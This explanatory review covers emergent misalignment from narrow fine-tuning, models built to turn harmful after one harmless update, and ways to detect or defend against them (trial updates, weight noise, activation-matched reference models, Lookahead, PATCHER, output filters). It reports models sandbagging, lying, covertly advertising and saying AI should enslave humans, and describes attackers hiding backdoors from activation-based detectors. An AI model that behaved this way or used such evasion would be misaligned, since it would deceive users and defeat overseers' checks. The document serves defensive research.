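Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) describes models trained on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The data included no other bad behaviour. On a set of unrelated questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after training was about 50%.

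Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in a model that had received only pretraining, so safety training does not cause it.

Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually kept refusing harmful requests, so a tester who checked only refusals after an update could miss the misalignment. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

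The effect takes some training to appear. Versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their preference for misaligned answers after about 40 steps. The data that produce the effect are also harmful, since each example shows the model doing something bad, though in one narrow area.

In some experiments the training data look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models trained on number sequences that a misaligned GPT-4.1 had written. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, and inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem.

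Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the model was like before the update. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this result holds up, a white-box test before the update could give some warning of misalignment that the model's answers at that point do not.

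### Changes in activations before changes in answers

A small experiment from a 2026 forum post suggests that activations may also reveal bad training data sooner than answers do. The researcher trained LoRA adapters for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on medical advice in which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples were bad. The researcher then compared the activations in one layer with those of a model trained only on good advice.

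With 5% bad advice, the activations already shifted 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they shifted 45% as far. Language models judging the answers to general questions flagged a meaningful share only when all the advice was bad. After an automated search for more revealing questions, the judges began to flag answers at 50% bad advice. This roughly agrees with a result Betley and colleagues cite, in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data to cause emergent misalignment.

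The experiment covered only two related models and one kind of bad data, on a small computing budget. The researcher calls the conclusions exploratory. Activations can also shift for harmless reasons, such as learning different medical facts. The post doesn't report how far apart two models trained only on good advice would be, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift at 5% is meaningful.

The researcher also did not update the models again to see whether bad behaviour would appear. The shift shows that the bad data had changed the models in a way the judges could not see, but not that the models were fragile.

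### How these failures compare with planted ones

The table sets some of these ordinary models beside a fragile one. The tests and judges differ, so only large differences are informative.

| Model | Training | Data | Unsafe or misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Llama 3B | 1 step | Harmless | 4.6% → 91.5% |
| Ordinary Llama 3B | 1 step | Harmless | 2.5% → 2.7% |
| Ordinary Llama 2 7B | 5 steps | Harmful | 0.3% → 50.0% |
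| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | About 25 steps | Harmless | 6.2% → 75.4% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Nearly 800 steps | Harmless | 6.2% → 44.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 6,000 examples | Insecure code | 0% → 20% |

Ordinary models needed more steps, although the gap may be smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 with AdamW, whose steps are usually larger than those in the one-step experiments. They also used harmful data for their five steps, while the fragile model needed only harmless data.

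In the worst cases, ordinary models became almost as unsafe as fragile ones, but they misbehaved in far fewer ways. Harmless fine-tuning made ordinary models comply with harmful requests, and it sometimes brought back facts that developers had tried to remove. It did not make Gloaguen and colleagues' unmodified models advertise a restaurant chain, and a single step of harmless fine-tuning did not make Bakman and colleagues' unmodified models lie.

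The likely reason is that pretraining gives a model harmful knowledge, and safety training then teaches it not to share that knowledge. Fine-tuning that wears away this safeguard exposes abilities the model already had, whereas an attacker can hide any behaviour they like in a model.

Guo and colleagues found signs that some of the safeguard remains even then. When they made every reply begin with an apology, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one updated Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer connects them with refusing. This is plausible, though opening with an apology makes a refusal more likely whether or not the model recognises the request as harmful.

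They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the updated one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations almost completely determine the next word.

Emergent misalignment fits neither description, because nobody had trained the models to misbehave later, and they mostly still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues point to research that found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". On this account, the update itself teaches the model to behave badly, and the model then does so outside the kind of task it was trained on.

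### Whether a hair trigger could arise by accident

Bakman writes in *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away* that ordinary training is "not likely" to produce models as fragile as the ones he helped build, but he still considers the question important because an accidental case could be catastrophic. The research paper by Bakman and colleagues leaves open whether such models arise naturally. It suggests that milder forms may, such as models that misbehave after several harmless updates or a few harmful ones. The studies of lost refusals already provide examples of both.

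There are good reasons to agree with Bakman about the extreme form. Even adversarial meta-training failed when the simulated step was very small. To fail this way, an ordinary model would have to reach an unusual arrangement of weights by chance, and the public models that Kim examined had well-balanced attention layers. But there is little direct evidence, because the one-step tests covered only two unmodified models.

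We can only guess how this might happen by accident. A developer might overtrain a model to refuse, which could leave it in the same sensitive state as Xie and colleagues' overfitted models. The models with 256 extra safety examples fit this idea, since they scored better before the update and worse after it. However, the larger set of safety examples did not consistently have the same effect, and a model in this state would probably also refuse many harmless requests.

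How developers select models could also contribute, because safety tests measure only the current weights. If some kinds of training both improve test scores and increase fragility, choosing the version with the best score would favour fragile models. None of these studies shows that this happens in practice.

Researchers could survey several hundred ordinary public models to get the first rough estimate of how many misbehave after a small update without having been trained to. They would question each model before and after one small gradient step on harmless data. This would take little compute, since each model needs only a single step. The survey could miss models that react only to other data or reveal the problem only under unusual questions.

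## Detecting fragile models and protecting later training

Testers cannot rule out that a model is fragile just by questioning it. If they have the weights, they can also change a copy of the model and question the copy, or compare the model's activations with those of another model. A user who is still unsure can protect the training run that might trigger the misbehaviour, or add a separate check on the model's outputs.

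### Trial updates

The most direct method is a trial update, in which the tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmless data and then runs the usual safety tests on it. People who plan to fine-tune the model anyway don't need a separate trial, because they can test the finished model before they use it, as Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. In their experiments the planted behaviour appeared after a few hundred steps, so a user could find it well before the end of a long run.

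Trials are more useful to people who approve models for others, such as a company's security team, but these people have to guess how their colleagues will train the model, and a wrong guess can hide the problem. One small training step on general instructions made Bakman and colleagues' models harmful, while a step of the same size on mathematics problems hardly affected them. The learning rate matters too. Gloaguen and colleagues' small Llama advertised a restaurant chain in 43.6% of its answers after standard fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 0.6% at double the learning rate.

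If 43.6% of answers contain an advertisement, a tester needs six questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.6%, the tester needs about 500. The tester also has to recognise the advertisement as a sign that something is wrong. Even before fine-tuning, the fragile Llama mentioned the chain in four or five of 1,500 answers (0.3%), while the control never did. Only a tester who knew which word to count could have found this difference at release.

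A trial that is too small to trigger the misbehavior can still be informative if the tester measures how far the answers move. Suppose the six-weight networks with k = 0 and k = 58 are both trained on the usual example with a step of 0.01 instead of 0.1. At (1, 1), the first network's answer falls from 1 to 0.98 and the second's falls from 1 to 0.4. Neither gives the forbidden −5, but the second answer has moved thirty times as far. In a language model, the tester could measure how much the probability of a harmful answer rises, since it may rise long before the model gives that answer. The tester would have to guess what the model is hiding, which the sensitivity bounds for compression also require.

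Ordinary models also lose some of their refusals when updated, so the tester should give one of them the same update for comparison. A clean result covers only the updates the tester tried, so several short trials with different data and learning rates are probably a better use of computing time than one long trial.

### Noise and quantization as substitutes

Fine-tuning a copy for thousands of steps takes a lot of compute, so Gloaguen and colleagues looked for changes that would trigger the same behaviour with less. They tried quantizing the model and adding random noise to its weights, neither of which requires training data. The table shows how often, in percent, two versions of their 1-billion-parameter Llama then mentioned the restaurant chain. The attacker trained one version with the noise term and the other without it. The noise size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes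 within each layer.

| Change to the weights | Trained with the noise term | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4-bit quantization | 91.8 | 55.5 |
| Noise of size 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Noise of size 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| Noise of size 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| Noise of size 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 |

When the change was large enough, both substitutes, noise and rounding, triggered more advertising than the 48.3% that real fine-tuning produced for this kind of model in the main experiment. A likely reason is that fine-tuning data also teaches the model to give normal answers.

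The test result depends heavily on the size of the change. A tester who stopped at 8-bit quantization, or at noise of size 0.5, would have approved both models, and the second model would have passed even at size 1. Since the right size probably differs between models, a tester should increase the noise gradually until the model stops producing sensible text.

The attacker never trained the model in the second column to misbehave under noise, but the simulated fine-tuning alone made it do so. This suggests that such a model behaves well only in a small region around its released weights, and that most large enough changes move it out of that region.

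The six-weight network shows why noise can reveal a fragile model even when the tester doesn't know the later update. Adding −0.1 to the first weight of W₂ changes the answer at (1, 1) from 1 to −4.9 when k = 58, but only to 0.9 when k = 0. Adding +0.1 gives 6.9 and 1.1, respectively. A random change is unlikely to produce exactly the forbidden answer, but it shows that the network with k = 58 is much more sensitive.

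These results come from one small model with one planted behaviour and include no untampered model for comparison. This gap is minor for advertising, which ordinary models almost never produce, but would be serious for refusals. Noise might damage any model's safety training, so without a control, a rise in harmful answers would be weak evidence of tampering. Gloaguen and colleagues also did not test the substitutes against an attacker who expected them and trained the model to behave well under noise and 4-bit rounding.

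Researchers have also used noise to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Noise may disturb whatever holds the model back and so raise its score, while an honest model's score should fall. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that this method sometimes worked but was unreliable, and that it failed to distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones that merely needed better prompting.

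Noise raised scores much less in models trained to sandbag than in models prompted to sandbag, whose scores typically about doubled. Estimating the gain also took many runs with different amounts of noise. Sandbagging is a different problem from fragility, but the result is a reason not to conclude from one advertising experiment that noise works as a general detector.

### Comparing activations with a reference model

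After applying a trial update, noise or quantization, a tester still has to question the model, and will miss a hidden behavior if none of the questions trigger it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a way to find questions that do, without knowing in advance what the behavior is.

They begin with a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model does not learn to write good answers. It learns to reproduce the suspect model's activations, by minimising

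Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_ref(x, l) − h_sus(x, l)‖²

where h_ref(x, l) and h_sus(x, l) are the activations of the reference and the suspect in layer l at the last token of prompt x. The sum runs over all the ordinary prompts and all the layers.

Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger of a hidden behaviour, so the reference learns how the suspect processes normal text but not what it does when the trigger appears. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. A large difference means the suspect is doing something the reference had no chance to learn.

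The search is practical because prompts that merely resemble the trigger also score highly. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model that had been given no information about any backdoor wrote the prompts, except that the researchers specified the subjects of a few groups.

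Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Any group above about 1.6 was in the top 5%. Someone reading the top of the list would have had a strong hint about the trigger.

The method worked on all eight backdoored models in the study, four of which came from other researchers. Prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues graded each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour all came first. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged at most 0.31.

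A Gemma model that sandbagged on multiple-choice questions scored 0.87. Two Chinese models that might censor political topics scored much lower, at 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

The study includes an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. Before this training, the Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518 and the backdoor worked every time. The strongest countermeasure lowered the group to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

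Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. A milder countermeasure makes this less certain. It pushed the group down to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, a result many attackers would accept. The test also covered only one backdoor, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Inputs triggered the behaviours in all of these models, so the method is unproven for fragile models. Storing a behaviour that appears only after an update might still alter a model's activations on related prompts, but the study did not include such a model.

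Haselhorst and colleagues point out that their method fails if the hidden computation also runs on ordinary prompts, because the reference then learns to copy it. This would happen with the six-weight network. When k = 58, the first hidden unit computes x₁ + 58x₂ for every input. A reference that matched the hidden units on (1, 0) and (0, 1) would match them on every input, so the tester would find no difference. A fragile language model might not store its behaviour in this way, so only an experiment can show whether the method would detect one.

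### How the Lookahead defence works

None of these tests can prove that a model isn't fragile, so users may have to fine-tune models they cannot fully trust. Lee and colleagues designed the Lookahead defence for this situation. It relies on the fact that a fragile model has to refuse harmful requests to pass tests at release. The user can record those refusals and train the model to keep them.

The user first builds a set of 50 examples, which Lee and colleagues call a safety buffer. For each example, the user gives the released model a harmful request from a public benchmark and stores the refusal. The same model then rewrites the request to remove the harmful intent but keep the setting. If the original request is to install software from an untrusted link, the rewritten one might be to open the official download page. The user keeps the example only if the model responds differently to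 the two versions.

During fine-tuning, the program previews each step before taking it. It computes the gradient on the user's own data and makes a temporary copy of the model with the weights

θ′ = θ − η sign(∇L_task(θ))

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the user's data, η is the learning rate, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero).

The program then measures two losses on the copy. Let ℓ be the loss of the stored refusal as an answer to the harmful request, and m the loss of the same refusal as an answer to the harmless version. The model should remain at least as likely to refuse the harmful request as it was at release, so ℓ should not rise. It should not become more likely to refuse the harmless one, so m should not fall. The full training loss is

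L_task(θ) + μ · average of [max(0, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ₀)) + max(0, m(θ₀) − m(θ′))]

where θ₀ stands for the released weights and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose ℓ was 0.5 and m was 6 at release. If the preview gives ℓ = 0.8 and m = 7, the model has become less likely to refuse the harmful request, and the penalty is 0.3. If it gives ℓ = 0.4 and m = 7, both changes are in the right direction and the penalty is zero. The penalty is one-sided, so it never rewards the model for refusing harmful requests more firmly than it did at release. The comparison is always with the released weights, so small losses of safety cannot add up unnoticed.

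The defence closely resembles the attack. The attacker simulates the user's training and rewards bad behaviour after it, while the user simulates the next step and penalises the loss of good behaviour. Both treat the simulated step as fixed when they compute the gradient, which avoids computing the Hessian.

The preview uses only the sign of the gradient, which suits AdamW because AdamW rescales the step for each weight. On a fragile Qwen3-4B chat model, its predicted changes in the buffer losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the changes after the real step, compared with 0.06 when Lee and colleagues used the raw gradient. Reproducing the AdamW step exactly raised the correlation to 1.00, but it took 260 times as much compute and protected the models slightly less well. They attribute the weaker protection to the exact step being smaller, which makes its effect on the buffer harder to detect.

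### Results for chat models

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three fragile chat models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with and without defences. They compared Lookahead with four earlier methods:

- Safety-mix adds safe responses to the user's training data.
- Lisa alternates between training on safe responses and training on the user's task.
- SafeDelta adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to limit the estimated loss of safety.
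- AsFT discourages updates that move away from a direction in weight space associated with safety.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 / 3.2 / 61.6 | 61.5 / 0.8 / 72.5 | 82.5 / 4.0 / 68.9 |
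| Safety-mix | 0.5 / 56.0 / 61.7 | 0.0 / 44.0 / 73.8 | 0.0 / 20.0 / 69.8 |
| Lisa | 1.5 / 21.2 / 64.7 | 4.5 / 6.0 / 78.5 | 6.0 / 14.8 / 73.2 |
| SafeDelta | 4.0 / 14.8 / 48.1 | 0.5 / 14.4 / 59.1 | 0.0 / 14.8 / 79.9 |
| AsFT | 87.0 / 12.8 / 64.6 | 53.5 / 0.4 / 77.6 | 19.0 / 11.6 / 71.2 |
| Lookahead | 1.0 / 7.6 / 62.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 / 74.1 | 2.0 / 6.0 / 68.8 |

Lookahead cut harmful compliance from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%. Safety-mix did the same, and SafeDelta and Lisa came close. Lookahead's main advantage is that the models still answered harmless questions. With Safety-mix, the smallest model refused more than half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 7.6% under Lookahead. Lisa gave better mathematics results than Lookahead on all three models, so a user who cared most about mathematics might prefer it.

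AsFT largely failed because it needs a trustworthy model to define the safe direction. The user in this experiment had only the fragile model, so AsFT protected the wrong direction.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of Lookahead one at a time on Qwen3-4B. Without the preview, harmful compliance was still 0.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 44.0%. Without the harmless versions of the requests, those refusals rose to 25.6%. Without the one-sided rule, mathematics accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.8%. Training on the model's own refusals therefore provides most of the protection against harmful answers, while these three parts limit the method's side effects.

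The protection lasted through further training. Harmful compliance was 1.0% after the user fine-tuned the same model on medical questions and 1.5% after they then fine-tuned it on programming exercises, compared with 64.5% and 73.0% without a defence. The user could keep the original buffer throughout.

A user can apply the defence without knowing whether the model is fragile. On a clean Qwen3-4B, harmful compliance after fine-tuning was 0.0% with Lookahead and 9.5% without it. The drawbacks were modest. With Lookahead, the model refused 9.6% of the harmless requests instead of 3.6%, and its accuracy in mathematics was 71.1% instead of 73.2%.

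The defence also helped with two kinds of model that already misbehaved at release. One had an input-triggered backdoor, and training had weakened the other's refusals. When a model rarely refused, Lee and colleagues asked it to write a refusal and stored the response. Harmful compliance after fine-tuning fell from as much as 74.5% to at most 12.0%.

The extra computation was moderate. A training step on the smallest model took 3.16 seconds, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 seconds for the other defences.

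### Results for agents

For agents, Lee and colleagues stored the released model's action instead of a refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions, averaged over both the situations the attacker had trained for and unfamiliar ones.

| Agent | At release | No defence | Safety-mix | Lisa | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | 93.9 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 13.2 | 90.2 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
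| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.3 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 27.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.3 | 64.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The rate of harmful actions fell from as high as 93.9% to at most 14.2%. These figures come from different agents, and Qwen3-4B improved by more than the difference between them. The agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as they did after undefended fine-tuning. The largest loss was 1.1 percentage points, and Granite improved by 2.4 points.

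Granite's 13.0% with Lookahead combines two different results. The agent took no harmful actions in the situations the attacker had trained for, but it took them in 26% of cases on the unfamiliar benchmark, the same rate as at release. The defence preserves the released model's behaviour, so faults the model already had may remain.

The 14.2% for Qwen2.5-VL is also favourable, because Lee and colleagues chose the penalty strength after seeing the results. They tried four strengths for this agent, got 20.3%, 14.2%, 28.6% and 17.8%, and used the one that best balanced safety and usefulness. A user who doesn't know what the model is hiding can't choose this way and might get a result no better than Lisa's. The choice mattered much less for the chat model on which they tried the same range, since harmful compliance stayed at or below 1.5% at every strength.

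The quality of the buffer may explain part of the difference. Another language model later judged all of the text agent's stored actions to be safe, but only 78% of the screen agent's. Lee and colleagues also deliberately replaced some examples with harmful ones. Replacing a quarter of the screen agent's buffer raised its rate of harmful actions from 6.4% to 20.8% in the situations the attacker had trained for, and replacing half raised it to 49.1%. In the chat model, replacing half raised harmful compliance only from 1.0% to 3.0%.

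### What the Lookahead tests leave open

Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The fragile models in their experiments came from a method published before the defence existed. This omission is important because the attacker builds the model first and can plan for whatever the user is likely to do.

The most obvious gap is behaviour that the buffer does not cover. The buffer contains harmful requests and the model's responses to them, and the behaviour planted in the tests also involved complying with harmful requests or instructions. A model trained to advertise a restaurant chain or give false answers to quiz questions after an update could start doing so without becoming any less likely to refuse the requests in the buffer, in which case the penalty would not discourage the change.

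Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may depend on how well the buffer covers the risks a user will face. In their experiments, protection extended to unfamiliar tools and new categories of risk, but the tests still involved harmful actions. A user could add ordinary questions and the model's current answers to the buffer, to preserve honesty as well as refusals. The published experiments do not test this addition, which might make the model harder to train for its new task.

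Lookahead also works only while the user is training the model. It doesn't help someone who quantizes the model or downloads a version that another person fine-tuned without protection.

### Safeguards trained in before release

A developer can also try to make a model resistant to later training before releasing it. One well-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2025. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning in each round, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. A second loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

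Simulating a long attack in every round is expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. The developer runs one simulated attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The next 1,000 training steps all reuse this change and minimise

α L(θ + δ; safe answers) + (1 − α) L(θ; safe answers)

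with α = 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack, and the second trains it to refuse at release. The developer then simulates a new attack and repeats the process, 15 times in all. This took 2.25 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, or 1.55 hours with the two parts running at the same time, compared with one hour for plain safety training.

The main tests fine-tuned each protected model on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems, then measured its compliance with AdvBench requests. When the harmful examples came from the collection the developer had used in the simulation, compliance was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with plain safety training. The rates were 37.1% and 70.4% with a second collection, and 71.4% and 76.1% with a third. PATCHER was thus considerably less protective when the developer had not anticipated the data, and with the third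 collection it was only slightly better than plain safety training.

TAR did worse than plain safety training in all three tests, with rates above 90%, though a rival's experiments on one small model may understate its performance. Later evaluations have found safeguards of this kind weaker than their developers first reported.

These methods are meant to protect an honest developer's model from an attacker who might fine-tune it later. With a fragile model, the attacker is instead the supplier, and the user who fine-tunes it means no harm.

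PATCHER's training objective is similar to the attacker's, except that PATCHER rewards good behaviour after a simulated change and the attacker rewards bad behaviour. Both produce a model that refuses harmful requests at release. A supplier can therefore claim to have made a model resistant to tampering when the training did the opposite, and users cannot check the claim by asking the model questions.

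Lee and colleagues leave such methods out of their comparison for this reason. An honest developer still has good reason to use them, since ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, but the methods don't protect against a dishonest developer.

### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. It might be a second model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, or a fixed rule about which actions an agent may take. Since a filter has its own weights or rules, updating the main model does not change the filter. It also works whether or not anyone knows that the main model is fragile.

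Llama-Guard, which graded the replies in the experiments with one-step updates, is the kind of classifier that people use as a filter, so its grades give a rough idea of what a filter could catch. It classed more than 91% of the fragile Llama's post-update replies to AdvBench requests as unsafe, and a filter that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped those replies.

However, Llama-Guard classed 43% of the replies on HarmfulQA as safe, so a filter based on it alone would have let those through, including any that were harmful. These scores don't measure how often such a filter would block acceptable answers in everyday use, which would determine whether people kept it switched on.

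Filters work best on harms that someone can recognise from the text. A safety classifier is unlikely to flag a wrong answer to a quiz question or a friendly mention of a restaurant. A filter would need a separate source of facts to catch false answers, and it would catch advertising only if someone had thought to check for it.

For agents, rules enforced by the surrounding software can be simpler and more reliable. These rules could require the user to confirm any email to a new address, or prevent the agent from typing passwords into unfamiliar pages. They would stop some of the most damaging actions in Lee and colleagues' examples, whatever caused the agent to attempt them. They would also interrupt legitimate work, and they would not prevent harm done through permitted actions.

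A user who doubts a model's supplier should not rely on a filter from the same supplier. Unlike a fixed rule about email addresses, a classifier is a neural network with weights that its owner may update, or compress to save money. It therefore needs new tests after each change, just as the main model does.
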